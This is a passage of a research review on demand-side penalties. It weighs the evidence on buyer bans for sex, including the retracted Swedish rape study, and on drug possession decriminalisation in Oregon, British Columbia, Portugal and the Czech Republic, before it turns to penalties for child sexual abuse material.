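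### Ireland's official review

The Republic's review began in 2020, and officials finished the analysis in August 2024. The review concluded that the law had made meaningful progress towards its aims, but it didn't measure the size of the market. Apart from police and court statistics, it relied on an online survey with 1,283 responses, 199 written submissions and a series of meetings. Anyone could take the survey, and only 6 percent of respondents said they worked in the sale of sex.

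Participants who opposed the law said it had pushed the trade underground and had not cut demand. Supporters believed it could cut demand but agreed that weak enforcement had limited its effect so far. Their admission is more informative than the overall verdict because they had a reason to say the opposite. Police reported one benefit: they could visit sellers to check on their safety because selling is no longer an offence.

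### Asking men whether they have paid for sex

Surveys can count buyers whom police never detect. In Sweden, about 13 percent of men said in 1996 that they had ever paid for sex, and about 8 percent said so in 2008. Regan quotes a more recent national figure of 9.4 percent, the lowest in the Nordic region.

The fall between 1996 and 2008 is too big for the law to explain easily, because the surveys asked men whether they had ever paid for sex. A man who paid in 1990 should still answer yes in 2008. If the surveys cover men aged 18 to 74, about a fifth of them pass the upper age limit in 12 years and are replaced by young men. Even if none of the young men had ever paid and none of the others started, the share would drop only from 13 to about 10 percent. A drop to 8 percent would mean that the men who left the age range were much more likely than average to have paid, that the samples differed,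 or that some men stopped admitting it.

Men may have underreported buying sex in surveys after 1999, when a yes could mean confessing to a crime. Those who had paid legally before then or abroad might also have become more ashamed of it. A ban that changes norms will therefore tend to reduce reported purchases, whether or not it reduces actual ones. The two effects are hard to separate using only survey questions about buying.

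Evidence that a ban changes norms is limited. *Do Laws Affect Attitudes?* (Kotsadam and Jakobsson, 2011) compared Norwegians with Swedes and found that Norway's ban had no effect on moral attitudes in the general population. The law made people more negative towards buying sex only in Oslo, where prostitution had been more visible. Vista Analyse reports that, in the same study, young men's attitudes to buying sex changed more than older men's. This does not show that their behaviour changed, but young men have most of their possible purchases still ahead of them.

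Before Northern Ireland's ban, 20 percent of men who paid for sex there said they would stop if it became a crime. In the 2019 review, 53.5 percent of those who answered said they had not cut back. Smith objects that many skipped the question and that the figure is only 35 percent of the whole sample. But the 35 percent figure treats every man who didn't answer as if he had bought less. About a third gave no answer, so the true share who hadn't cut back could be anywhere between 35 and 70 percent.

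### What sellers report about safety and income

A ban can reduce the number of sales while making the remaining ones worse for sellers. In Norway, women who sold on the street told Vista Analyse that their bargaining position was weaker than before and that they worried more about safety. Nervous customers wanted to agree quickly, which left the women less time to judge whether a man was dangerous. Sellers had to work more to earn what they had earned in 2008, and they seemed less willing to report a violent customer to the police, although buying sex was now an offence and selling it was not.

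The Norwegian evaluation found no clear evidence of more violence against street sellers. Police had noticed no rise, but this is weak evidence if sellers had become less willing to go to the police. The study therefore doesn't establish whether violence increased.

Le Bail, Giametta and Rassouw (2018) surveyed and interviewed sex workers in France for the charity Médecins du Monde. Most said that their income had fallen and their living conditions had worsened since the 2016 law. The model predicts the loss of income, and supporters of the ban may see it as a sign of success, but it directly harms women who have no other work. Studies like this one miss people who have stopped selling sex and those who never started because of the law.

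The Belfast team reported that it could not attribute any increase in crime against sellers to the ban, but that sellers were more afraid of crime and felt more stigmatised. The Northern Irish figures on harassment and other nuisance offences come partly from a safety app for sellers. Smith points out that recorded harassment across Northern Ireland rose by 46 percent over the same years, so a rise among sellers is not necessarily due to the ban.

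Some evidence supports the worry that cautious customers leave first. Backus and Nguyen cite research on tighter British rules introduced in 2007 and 2009, which did not ban buying outright. Demand didn't change, but the customers became riskier. But Backus and Nguyen also found that gonorrhoea and chlamydia infections among women fell after Northern Ireland's ban, as they might if there were fewer purchases.

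None of these studies can test Lee and Persson's prediction that coerced sales fall along with voluntary ones, because nobody has reliable counts of either from before and after a ban.

### Do the bans increase rape?

Some economists have argued that men who can't buy sex will commit more rapes. This is an extreme claim about displacement to another offence, because it treats rape as a substitute for buying sex. If it were right, the additional rapes could outweigh any benefit of the laws. Many people find the assumption about men offensive. A ban might also have other effects on sexual violence and its reporting. For instance, sellers might face more dangerous customers, or victims might become more willing to report.

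Gao and Petrova (2022) compared European countries that changed their prostitution laws at different times, so each country could serve as a comparison for the others. Reported rape fell where countries liberalised their laws and rose by a larger amount where they tightened them. A coincidence in a single year can't produce the whole result, as it could in a study of one country.

But the outcome is the number of rapes that police record, and countries define and count rape differently and revise their definitions. If a government that tightens its prostitution law also widens its definition of rape or encourages victims to come forward, recorded rape will go up even if the number of attacks doesn't change. According to Nordic Model Now's *Myth*, an anonymous data scientist found many serious problems in the statistics, failed to persuade the journal's editor to investigate and then went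 to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research. The group has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the objection about definitions holds whoever is right about the rest.

Using police records from 67 areas across the UK, Backus and Nguyen also found that sexual assaults on women increased in Northern Ireland after the ban. They had reason to believe that other influences on recorded assaults were changing at different rates in different places. They used extra comparisons to allow for this, but their data still include only one region affected by the ban.

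Rhode Island is sometimes cited too. After its courts unexpectedly made indoor prostitution legal in 2003, sexual violence there fell by about 30 percent compared with other states. But the change applied to sellers as well as buyers, so it isn't evidence about a ban on buying alone.

### The retracted Swedish study

In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published research claiming that Sweden's ban on buying sex had increased reported rapes by 44 to 62 percent. He used monthly police figures for Sweden's 21 counties and a method called regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in an outcome when a law takes effect. Here that meant a jump in reported rapes above their earlier trend in January 1999.

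His regression also included controls for each county, calendar month and year. Year controls are normally sensible because they account for anything that made a whole year unusual. But the ban took effect on 1 January 1999, so the variable for the ban equals 1 in every month of 1999, 2000 and 2001 and 0 in every earlier month, which makes it the sum of the controls for those three years. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effects of those years. It has no unique solution, and a statistical program has to drop a variable before it can produce an estimate.

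Joop Adema, Olle Folke and Johanna Rickne show in *Re-analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* that standard commands would have dropped the ban variable and reported no estimate for it. Ciacci's command gave priority to variables listed earlier, and he had listed the ban first, so the program kept it and dropped the controls for the year 2001 and the month of December.

The regression did not control for December, when reported rapes are usually lower than in January, so the variable for the ban picked up this seasonal difference. The difference was about 0.10 on the regression's logarithmic scale, while the part of the ban variable not explained by the other controls differed by only about 0.2 between the two months. Dividing 0.10 by 0.2 gives 0.5, close to the headline estimate.

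The critics didn't have his data, but they downloaded the same public crime figures and nearly reproduced his main result, getting 0.557 where he got 0.555. They then changed the controls one at a time.

| Controls in the regression | Estimated effect of the ban | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As published (county, year and month) | 0.557 | 0.308 |
| Without year controls | 0.001 | 0.072 |
| Without month controls | −0.166 | 0.211 |
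| Without year or month controls | −0.007 | 0.067 |
| As published, but with months listed before years | 0.124 | 0.265 |

The last row is the most damaging. The order in which a program reads the controls has nothing to do with crime or law, yet changing it cut the estimate by more than three-quarters. The critics also tested false start dates for the ban (January of 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2002), and most gave effects about as large as the real date did.

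The raw figures alone cast doubt on the claimed 44 to 62 percent jump in rapes. In the two years before the ban, the counties together recorded about 129 rapes a month of people aged 15 or over. A rise of that size would have added between 57 and 80 a month from January 1999, but the national count was flat around that date. Recorded rapes did roughly double, but much later, and Sweden widened its legal definition of rape in 2005.

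The journal's editor-in-chief asked another of its editors and two subject experts to examine the dispute. In *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci* (Flores-Lagunes, 2024), they found no misconduct and thought that neither Ciacci nor the peer reviewers had noticed the problem. They called it a "fundamental error" and said that the true estimate was probably smaller and less precise. They preferred to replace the year controls with a simple curve over time. They also regretted how the critics had treated Ciacci on social media and in emails.

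Ciacci then published a new analysis in March 2025, reporting that the results were not robust. The journal at first let both papers stand, but retracted the original in June 2025 because its conclusions "are incorrect and are not supported by the data", according to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026).

Ciacci disputes this. Writing to the publisher, Ciacci (2025) argued that the new estimates didn't refute the old ones because they were still large and positive, though not statistically significant. He also believes that renewed criticism online prompted the retraction, which the publisher denies. In a separate response, *Re-analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)*, he applied his critics' method to a corrected sample and concluded that the large estimate did not come from a coding mistake.

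He is right that a result which isn't robust may still be true. But the original paper reported an effect, and its main regression had measured something else. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), in *Still no reform effect, just overfitted control functions and inflated precision*, attribute the later estimates to curves so flexible that they bend sharply near the date of the ban and create a jump, and to a method that overstates their precision. The same specification gives large effects at many dates when nothing happened.

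They also say that Ciacci's 2025 paper coded the seasons in a way that brought back the original problem, and that fixing this halves the estimates and makes them statistically insignificant. Ciacci replies that the error was a typo in the paper's description, not in the code, and that the critics admit in an appendix that a correctly implemented method can produce large and significant estimates. But such estimates are easy to find if a researcher can choose among many curves. The test with false dates is a better way to judge whether they are meaningful, and its results count against Ciacci's findings.

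The critics have since published a peer-reviewed version, *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape* (Adema, Folke and Rickne, 2026). It covers all five methods in the original paper, as well as the 2025 follow-up. Some of the other methods were described as using fines but used police reports instead, and Sweden issued only ten fines in 1999. After correcting each method to match its description, the critics found no evidence that the ban increased rape.

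Another withdrawn study, a working paper by Perrotta Berlin, Immordino and colleagues, had found that the Swedish ban increased violence against women, mostly at home. They retracted it on 27 June 2023 because of a coding error. Backus and Nguyen had written in 2021 that only two previous studies of buyer bans, this paper and earlier work by Ciacci on Sweden, used methods designed to identify causal effects.

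### What one national reform can show

These failures all occur because difference-in-differences needs an unaffected group, and a law that changes nationwide on one day leaves none. Splitting the country into 21 counties gives more rows of data but doesn't help, because all 21 got the law at once and share the same national events. Adema and colleagues argue that Ciacci's regression in effect had only one observation of the law change, and so overstated the precision of its estimates.

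Data from a single reform can still rule out a large, sudden effect. Chance alone would typically move a monthly count of 129 rapes by about 11. An extra 57 would be hard to miss, so the flat Swedish figures are strong evidence against Ciacci's claim. But the data can't exclude a rise or fall of about six, or 5 percent, because ordinary variation would hide it.

Supporters of the Swedish law say that it changes norms over a generation, but such a slow effect is even harder to measure because it looks like any other trend over the same period, including the spread of the internet. If the law had taken effect in some counties before others, researchers could have compared them. Sweden's government had no reason to introduce it that way in 1999, and no other country has done so since.

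Neighbouring countries are the obvious comparison, but sellers and buyers can travel to them, so the comparison mixes prevention with displacement. Northern Ireland comes closest to a good test because the rest of the UK shared most of its laws and institutions. Backus and Nguyen judged their result by treating each of 38 British regions as if it had adopted the ban and checking how often a gap as large as Northern Ireland's appeared. With one real case and 38 pretend ones, the smallest probability this test can give is 1 in 39, or about 3 percent, and their main result reached it. Stronger evidence would require another region with its own ban.

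## Drug possession penalties in natural experiments

Drug possession is the demand-side offence that police enforce most. In the United States, the FBI reported about 1.6 million arrests linked to drug offences in 2024, according to *Community supervision during Oregon's partial decriminalization Measure 110* (2026). That figure includes sellers, but it is far higher than the 15 arrests for buying sex that police in Northern Ireland made in three and a half years. Drug laws also often change in one state or province at a time, so researchers can compare it with unaffected neighbours, which they couldn't do with Sweden's nationwide ban on buying sex.

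The drawback is that most of these governments removed a penalty rather than adding one, so researchers have to infer its effect from what happens afterward. If deaths rise, the penalty may have been preventing deaths.

### When a repeal can't show what a penalty did

The effect of a repeal doesn't show the full effect of the original penalty if police had largely stopped enforcing the law beforehand, because the repeal removes only what is left of the penalty. In British Columbia, the Canadian province that ran a decriminalisation pilot from 2023, Vancouver's police had used wide discretion over possession since 2006, and federal prosecutors had looked for alternatives to charges since 2020. The Government of British Columbia's *Decriminalization Data Report to Health Canada* (2026) counts 2,145 possession offences between November 2019 and January 2020, and 1,272 in the same three months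 just before the pilot.

It also fails if people keep the habits they formed under the old law. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* that fifty years of criminal penalties have made people reluctant to call an ambulance for an overdose, and nobody knows how long that reluctance will last. The error can also be in the opposite direction. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. If so, a new penalty imposed on people who already use drugs might achieve less than an old one did.

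The direct test of a possession penalty is to introduce one where there was none. The Czech Republic did this in 1999, and Washington State, British Columbia and Oregon have since restored penalties they had removed. Colorado is a weaker case because possession was already a crime there, so a study of it tests only the effect of a harsher penalty. The state's 2022 law turned possession of 1 to 4 grams of any drug containing fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, from a misdemeanour into a felony, according to *Implementation of a Statewide Fentanyl Possession Law and Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* (2025).

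Most of the research counts deaths, which combine two things that a penalty might affect separately:

$D = N \times r$

Here $N$ is the number of people who use drugs and $r$ is each user's risk of dying. If the drug supply becomes 50 percent more lethal while a penalty persuades 10 percent of users to stop, deaths still rise by 35 percent (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). So deaths alone can't show whether a penalty reduced use. They also can't show where people use drugs or how much an arrest harms them, both of which can change while deaths stay the same.

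### Portugal and the Czech Republic

In July 2001, Portugal made possessing up to ten days' supply of a drug an administrative offence instead of a crime. Police still confiscate the drugs and send the person to a panel of legal, health and social work professionals. The panel can impose a fine, but it usually suspends the case if the person isn't dependent or agrees to treatment. The reform therefore kept a demand-side control but moved it from the criminal courts to these panels.

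The best-known evaluation, Hughes and Stevens's *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (2010), compared Portugal with Spain and Italy. Between 2001 and 2007, the share of Portuguese adults who had ever used an illegal drug rose from 7.8 to 12 percent, while the share who had done so in the past year rose only from 3.4 to 3.7 percent. The increase in lifetime use is weak evidence of the law's effect, because lifetime use rises whenever older people who never came across drugs leave the survey's age range. Lifetime use also grew in Spain and Italy. The estimated number of people with serious drug problems fell slightly in Portugal.

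After Portugal decriminalized drug possession, drug-related harm fell more clearly than drug use. According to the British Columbian government's report, drug deaths and new HIV infections dropped significantly over five years. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Felix that links the reform to fewer overdose deaths.

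But Portugal was expanding treatment at the same time, from about 23,700 people in 1998 to about 38,500 in 2008, and treatment for opioid dependence prevents deaths whether or not possession is a crime. Portuguese courts had also rarely imprisoned people only for using drugs before 2001, so the old penalty was lighter in practice than the word "criminal" suggests. The Portuguese record is good evidence that a country can stop prosecuting users without a surge in use, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the law.

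The Czech Republic had not treated personal possession as an offence since 1990, but from January 1999 a new law punished anyone holding an amount "greater than small", a phrase that it left undefined. The government commissioned an evaluation, which Zábranský, Mravčík and colleagues published in 2001. They tested hypotheses based on the promises of the law's supporters, including that drugs would become harder to get and that fewer people would use them. The evidence supported neither of these. The evaluators also found that enforcement had raised costs to society, and concluded that the penalty was not worth those costs.

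This is the clearest case of a government adding a penalty, but the law's effect is hard to isolate. The evaluators had about two years of data and no unaffected country for comparison. Drug use was growing across central Europe at the time, so it might have grown faster without the law. If the law discouraged teenagers from starting, that effect would also take longer than two years to show up. In 2010 a new criminal code kept possession illegal but set lower penalties for cannabis than for other drugs.

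### Oregon and the arrival of fentanyl

In November 2020, Oregon voters passed Measure 110, which made the state the first in the US to remove criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug. It took effect on 1 February 2021. Police could still issue a $100 ticket, which people could cancel by phoning a health screening line. The measure also set aside millions of dollars for treatment and housing, but the state didn't pay out most of the money until after August 2022. Studies that end before then measure the effect of removing the penalties with little influence from the new funding.

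Overdose deaths in Oregon rose by about 50 percent in 2021. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise was due to Measure 110, which decriminalized possession of small amounts of drugs.

Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, built a synthetic control from other states and estimated that Oregon's measure caused 181 additional deaths between its start and the end of 2021, 23 percent more than expected. The estimate is 182 in the version published in 2023. Joshi, Rivera and colleagues (2023) also used a synthetic control, but with more detailed death records and a slightly longer period, and they included Washington State. They found no significant change in overdose deaths in either state. Their study period for Oregon was February 2021 to March 2022, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicised the work.

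The two studies covered in the newspapers produced similar estimates, although they seemed to contradict each other. Joshi and colleagues put the average gap between Oregon and its synthetic control at about 0.27 deaths per 100,000 people a month. When Zoorob and colleagues re-ran Spencer's difference-in-differences model, they got 0.25. The disagreement is mostly about whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. Joshi and colleagues repeated their analysis as if other states had changed their laws, as Backus and Nguyen did with British regions, and Oregon's gap did not stand out. Spencer's model bases its precision on variation between months and states, which makes an estimate look more precise than it is when a study has only one or two reforms.

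Neither study properly accounted for fentanyl, which reached the illegal drug supply of different states at different times, moving roughly from east to west. Zoorob and colleagues dated its arrival in each state to the half-year with the largest jump in the share of police drug samples in which forensic laboratories found it. That was late 2014 in New England, late 2020 in Washington State, and early 2021 in Oregon, the same half-year that Measure 110 took effect.

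This timing makes a simple comparison misleading. By 2021 most of the comparison states had already had their jump in deaths, so deaths in Oregon would have risen faster than in those states even if its voters had rejected the measure. The surge also extended beyond Oregon. *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere* (Shin, LaForge and colleagues, 2022) reports that deaths involving illicit fentanyl in the western United States rose by 94 percent between July 2019 and December 2020, before the measure took effect.

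Zoorob and colleagues estimated what Oregon's death rate would have been without the measure, using data on all the comparison states from 2008 to 2022. Before they adjusted for fentanyl, Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected, or about 310 more deaths over 2021 and 2022. After they added the fentanyl share, the estimate became 0.51 fewer deaths per 100,000 and was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over the two years. Adding the same variable to Spencer's model cut its estimate from 0.25 to 0.09, which was no longer significant.

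In the adjusted model, each additional percentage point in fentanyl's share of the police samples is associated with 0.16 more deaths per 100,000 people per half-year. If that share rose 11 or 12 points more in Oregon than the comparison predicts, the difference alone would account for the entire change of 1.83.

This seemed to settle the argument for about two years, until Hall and colleagues (2026) reopened it in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*. Using synthetic controls, they estimate about 1,186 additional deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023, and 1,895 in Washington. They object to the fentanyl share as a measure because it depends on what police send to the laboratory.

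Suppose police used to submit 100 samples, 20 of which contained fentanyl. After the repeal, they stop submitting much of the methamphetamine and heroin they find on users, so the number of samples without fentanyl falls from 80 to 40. The share with fentanyl rises from 20 to 33 percent although the drug supply hasn't changed. At 0.16 deaths per percentage point, a statistical model would attribute 2.1 deaths per 100,000 to fentanyl, which is more than the whole gap it was supposed to explain, and any real effect of the repeal would disappear from the estimate.

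This objection is serious, but it holds only if police lost interest in other drugs faster than in fentanyl. If both kinds of sample had halved, the share would have stayed at 20 percent. Hall and colleagues report that the effect on deaths remains positive when they measure fentanyl in other ways. Zoorob and colleagues show that fentanyl surged in all four neighbouring states at about the same time, so decriminalisation can't have caused its arrival. Their finding doesn't resolve the objection about how fentanyl is measured.

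| Study | Period after the change in Oregon | Adjustment for fentanyl | Estimated effect on deaths in Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | February to December 2021 | None | 182 more (23 percent) |
| Joshi and colleagues | February 2021 to March 2022 | Only to check the model's fit | No significant change |
| Zoorob and colleagues, first model | 2021 and 2022 | None | About 310 more |
| Zoorob and colleagues, second model | 2021 and 2022 | Share of police samples | Between 289 fewer and 117 more |
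| Hall and colleagues | 2021 to 2023 | Several measures compared | About 1,186 more |

Fentanyl probably explains most of the rise, since deaths also rose elsewhere when it arrived. The repeal may have had a smaller harmful effect, or none. The largest estimates are hard to reconcile with the formula for deaths above. If Spencer's 23 percent increase came from extra users, the number of people at risk would have had to grow by almost a quarter in 11 months. Otherwise, existing users would have had to take more drugs, or take them in more dangerous ways, because the police could no longer arrest them.

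### Washington and Oregon bring penalties back

Washington's supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law in February 2021, and the legislature made possession a misdemeanour from late July. Zoorob and colleagues found that overdose deaths accelerated after the misdemeanour law took effect, the opposite of what we would expect if penalties prevented those deaths.

That result is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems. Fentanyl was still spreading through Washington, and the new law told police to refer people to services for their first two offences, so the expected penalty stayed low. The result does show that making possession an offence again isn't enough to reverse a rise in deaths when the drug supply is getting worse.

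In April 2023, a DHM Research poll found that 63 percent of Oregon voters wanted to bring back criminal penalties for drug possession (OPB, 2023). The legislature voted to restore them in March 2024. Possession has been a misdemeanour since September 2024, punishable by up to six months in jail (Medical Xpress, 2024).

Studies of that change will face the fentanyl problem in reverse, because drug deaths across the United States fell by 27 percent in 2024, according to CKPG Today's *B.C. to end drug decriminalization project, after 'challenging' three-year-experiment*. A fall in Oregon after September 2024 would look like a success for the restored penalty, just as the rise in 2021 looked like a failure of the repeal. Researchers would have to test whether Oregon's deaths fell faster than those of states at the same stage of the epidemic.

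### British Columbia's pilot

From 31 January 2023, a federal exemption allowed adults in British Columbia to carry up to 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or MDMA without arrest, charge or seizure. On 7 May 2024, after complaints about public drug use, the federal government narrowed the exemption at the province's request to private homes, places where homeless people were legally sheltering, and some health services. In January 2026 the province announced that it would not ask for a renewal, and the pilot ended on 31 January. The health minister said the pilot "hasn't delivered the results we hoped for", according to *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026), a local news account.

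The province removed a penalty, restored it in public places and then restored it everywhere, while the rest of Canada kept its laws. The average monthly number of possession offences that police recorded closely tracked these changes.

| Period | Possession offences a month | Seizures under 2.5 grams a month |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the pilot | 509 | 135 |
| First exemption (February 2023 to April 2024) | 165 | 7 |
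| Narrower exemption (May 2024 to January 2026) | 446 | 63 |

A controlled study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2026, described in the same news account, compared the province with the rest of the country from August 2020 to March 2025. Recorded possession incidents fell by 39 percent against their earlier trend, then rose by 68 percent after the May 2024 change. The raw count fell by 70 percent, from about 625 a month to 188, but incidents had already been falling for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect.

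The pilot had no clear effect on deaths. The monthly rate averaged 4.05 per 100,000 people aged 12 and over before the pilot, 4.27 during it and 3.37 after the partial return of penalties. Compared with the earlier trend, the rate during the pilot was 19 percent lower in British Columbia and 25 percent lower in Ontario, where the law had not changed, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier study of the pilot's first year, announced by Dalhousie University (2025), also found no significant change in deaths or hospital admissions compared with the rest of Canada.

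The apparent effect of British Columbia's pilot can depend on which province it is compared with. CKPG Today reports that deaths in 2023 rose by 8 percent in British Columbia and 4 percent in Ontario, which makes the pilot look harmful. British Columbia's government reports increases of 5 percent in the province and 17 percent in Alberta, which makes the pilot look protective.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree with the first-year study about hospital admissions. They compared British Columbia with a weighted mix of six other provinces through the end of 2023, and found that decriminalisation added 1.27 opioid overdose admissions per 100,000 people per quarter, or about 71 a quarter in a province of 5.6 million. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and was no longer significant when they left out two provinces that had run small pilots of their own. British Columbia had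 also been prescribing opioids to people at risk of overdose since 2020, a policy called safer supply, so the study measures what decriminalisation added to that policy.

More admissions could mean that more people overdosed or that people had become less afraid to call for help, which was one of the policy's aims. If people were less afraid to call, admissions are a poor measure of the policy's effect on harm.

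Nguyen and colleagues found no significant change in deaths, but the range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.93 fewer deaths per 100,000 people each quarter to 1.98 more. In total, that is about 52 fewer to 111 more deaths a quarter. There were roughly 650 drug deaths a quarter in 2023, so the data can't rule out a fall of 8 percent or a rise of 17 percent. They do count against an effect as large as the one Spencer estimated for Oregon.

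The effect might be small because the pilot removed a threat that most users could already largely ignore. Suppose 50,000 people in the province bought drugs once a day, an invented but reasonable figure. That makes 1.5 million purchases a month against 509 recorded offences, or about one offence for every 3,000 purchases. Over a year, a daily buyer would have had about a 12 percent chance of a recorded encounter with the police, and many encounters ended without a charge.

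The death counts since the pilot ended don't show that penalties work either. The coroner counted 109 deaths in May 2026, the fewest in any month since February 2020, but deaths had been falling since 2024, when the pilot was still running. The study in the medical journal points to the drug supply as the more likely cause of the decline. In a commentary published alongside it, Alexis Crabtree and Alissa Greer mention China's restrictions on exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

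### Punishing sellers but not users in Britain

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect in May 2016, targeted "legal highs", new drugs that chemists had designed to escape existing bans. The Act punishes making, selling and importing them, but possession for personal use is a crime only in prison. It is therefore a supply-side control and a useful contrast with laws that penalize possession.

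Open selling fell sharply, and the government reported that more than 300 shops had stopped stocking the products. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used such a drug in the past year fell from 0.7 percent in 2015–16 to 0.4 percent in 2016–17, and among people aged 16 to 24 it fell from 2.6 to 1.2 percent. Casual use therefore seems to have dropped by about half without any threat of penalties for users, mostly because high-street shops no longer sold the drugs.

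Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales followed a different pattern, falling from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rising to 125 in 2018. Part of the mismatch arises because the survey covers only ordinary households. It misses prisoners and people sleeping rough, who were the heaviest users of synthetic cannabinoids, sold as "Spice". Street dealers took over the supply of these drugs from shops. Young people who had bought a packet out of curiosity could stop, but dependent users had to find another seller.

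The government's 2018 review couldn't establish how many former users had moved to other drugs. Use of Class A drugs such as cocaine rose among young adults over the same years, but that rise had started before the Act.

The contrast is imperfect because in December 2016 the government moved many synthetic cannabinoids into an older law that does punish possession. From then on, users of the most harmful group faced a penalty while users of the rest did not, and the deaths of 2018 came after this change. The government did the same with laughing gas in November 2023. Its use among people aged 16 to 24 had already roughly halved since early 2020, so that fall can't be credited to the new possession offence.

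### Where people use drugs

Much of the political argument over decriminalisation concerned drug use in streets and parks. The BC Centre for Disease Control's *Decriminalization in B.C* reports that nobody has collected systematic evidence on whether public drug use rose or fell. British Columbia reversed part of its policy because of public drug use, which no agency was measuring. People who saw more of it may well have been right, but homelessness was also a likely cause, and a count from before 2023 would have helped to separate its effect from that of decriminalisation.

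In Oregon, police officials said that the repeal had hampered their efforts to deal with public use. The most practical argument for a possession offence is that it gives an officer grounds to act when someone is smoking fentanyl at a bus stop. A law against using drugs in public would give the same grounds without applying to people at home, and British Columbia attempted this in 2024 by narrowing its exemption.

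Drug Policy Facts' *Impact of Recriminalization of Drug Possession in British Columbia, Canada* quotes findings from *Stable patterns, shifting risks* (Ali, Mende-Gibson and colleagues, 2025) on where people used drugs after recriminalization. Many people with housing kept using drugs in private, where nobody may be on hand to help with an overdose, instead of going to a supervised site. Homeless people feared arrest and had few places left where they could legally use drugs. These interviews can't show how common either response was, but they suggest that a penalty can move drug use out of sight while doing little to reduce it.

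### What arrests cost users

An arrest, charge or conviction can lead to someone losing a job or a home. That risk may deter others from using drugs, but the penalties only harm people who continue.

Confiscating drugs may also be dangerous. British Columbia's report cites a 2024 review in which most studies linked police seizures to a higher risk of overdose. The proposed reason is that people who lose their drugs rush to replace them, sometimes by going into debt or selling sex. Police may also seize more drugs in places and months where overdoses are already common, so seizures might not cause all of the added risk.

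The official count may overstate how much the pilot reduced seizures. Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026) describes a study in which people in Vancouver reported more seizures in the pilot's first year. The police records cover the whole province and the study covers one city, which may account for the difference. But officers might also take drugs from people without recording it, in which case an informal penalty would have continued after the legal one was reduced.

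In Portugal, arrests for drug crimes fell from more than 14,000 in 2000 to between 5,000 and 5,500 a year after the reform. People who would once have faced a criminal case went to a panel instead.

### The case for penalties and the case against

Supporters of penalties can cite Hall and colleagues' estimates, the strongest evidence that removing penalties increased deaths. They can also fairly argue that short studies miss people who would start using drugs ten years later. But both sides can use delayed effects to explain away unfavourable short-term results, since supporters of decriminalisation also say that its health benefits take years to appear.

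Their better argument is that a penalty gives people a reason to accept help. Oregon's $100 ticket gave them almost no reason, because they could ignore it without much consequence, and hardly anyone phoned the screening line. Crabtree and Greer make a similar criticism of British Columbia, which removed penalties without building a structured route into treatment or keeping an administrative penalty that might encourage people to take it. Daniel Myran, senior author on the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* study, also faults politicians for promising the public major health benefits from what was mainly a change in policing.

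Penalties for drug possession are certain to harm the people police arrest, and opponents ask what the public gains in return. In the Czech Republic and Washington, adding or restoring a penalty brought no visible fall in drug use or deaths. In British Columbia, deaths followed the same trend as in provinces that hadn't changed their laws, both when the penalty was removed and when it was partly restored. These reforms most consistently changed the number of people police recorded for possession.

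The studies therefore do not show that penalties on users save lives, at least at the level of enforcement in these places. The evidence against penalties is also weaker than campaigners suggest, because the studies could have missed a 10 percent rise or fall in deaths. In a province with 2,589 drug deaths in 2023, that would be about 260 lives a year.

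## Penalties and warning messages for people who seek child sexual abuse material

There are very few natural experiments on penalties for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because nearly all changes to these laws have made them stricter. Most countries now punish possession, many also punish viewing the material online without saving it, and hardly any government has repealed such an offence. Drug penalties were easier to study because governments removed them and brought them back, one state or province at a time. The evidence is better for a milder demand-side control, the warning shown to people who search for CSAM, because a website can show it to some users and not to others.

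### Penalties for possession and viewing

Child sexual abuse images record a crime, and the victims suffer again when strangers look at them, so a government can justify punishing possession even if it deters nobody. Supporters also expect punishment to reduce demand and therefore abuse.

In the best-known population study, *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (2011), Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss compared crime records from before and after 1989, when the end of communist rule also ended a ban on all pornography. Recorded child sexual abuse fell significantly after the ban ended, although possessing CSAM did not become a specific crime there until 2007. They noted similar declines in Denmark and Japan, which also had long periods without a possession offence, and suggested that some potential abusers use images as a substitute. If that were right, a possession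 penalty could push people towards a far worse offence.

The Czech figures don't show that the lack of a possession offence reduced abuse. The end of communism also changed the police, the economy and people's willingness to report crimes. The study compares a country that banned all pornography with the same country after it lifted the ban, so it doesn't measure the effect of an offence that covers only CSAM. Abuse also fell in the United States, even though possession became a federal crime there in 1990. David Finkelhor and Lisa Jones, who track American child protection data, found that confirmed cases of child sexual abuse dropped by roughly 60 percent between 1992 and 2010.

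Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence on whether laws against viewing or possessing CSAM reduce searches for it. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, gave countries an "affinity" score, which measures how much more often their users searched for CSAM than their other searches would predict. Steel attributed heavy searching from Russia and the Czech Republic partly to the lack of laws against viewing, but the Czech Republic had outlawed possession in 2007. On Google, Sweden scored 123 and Russia 60, although Sweden had punished possession since 1999. Japan does fit Steel's explanation, since it had the highest score on Yandex, the Russian search engine, and made simple possession a crime only in 2014.

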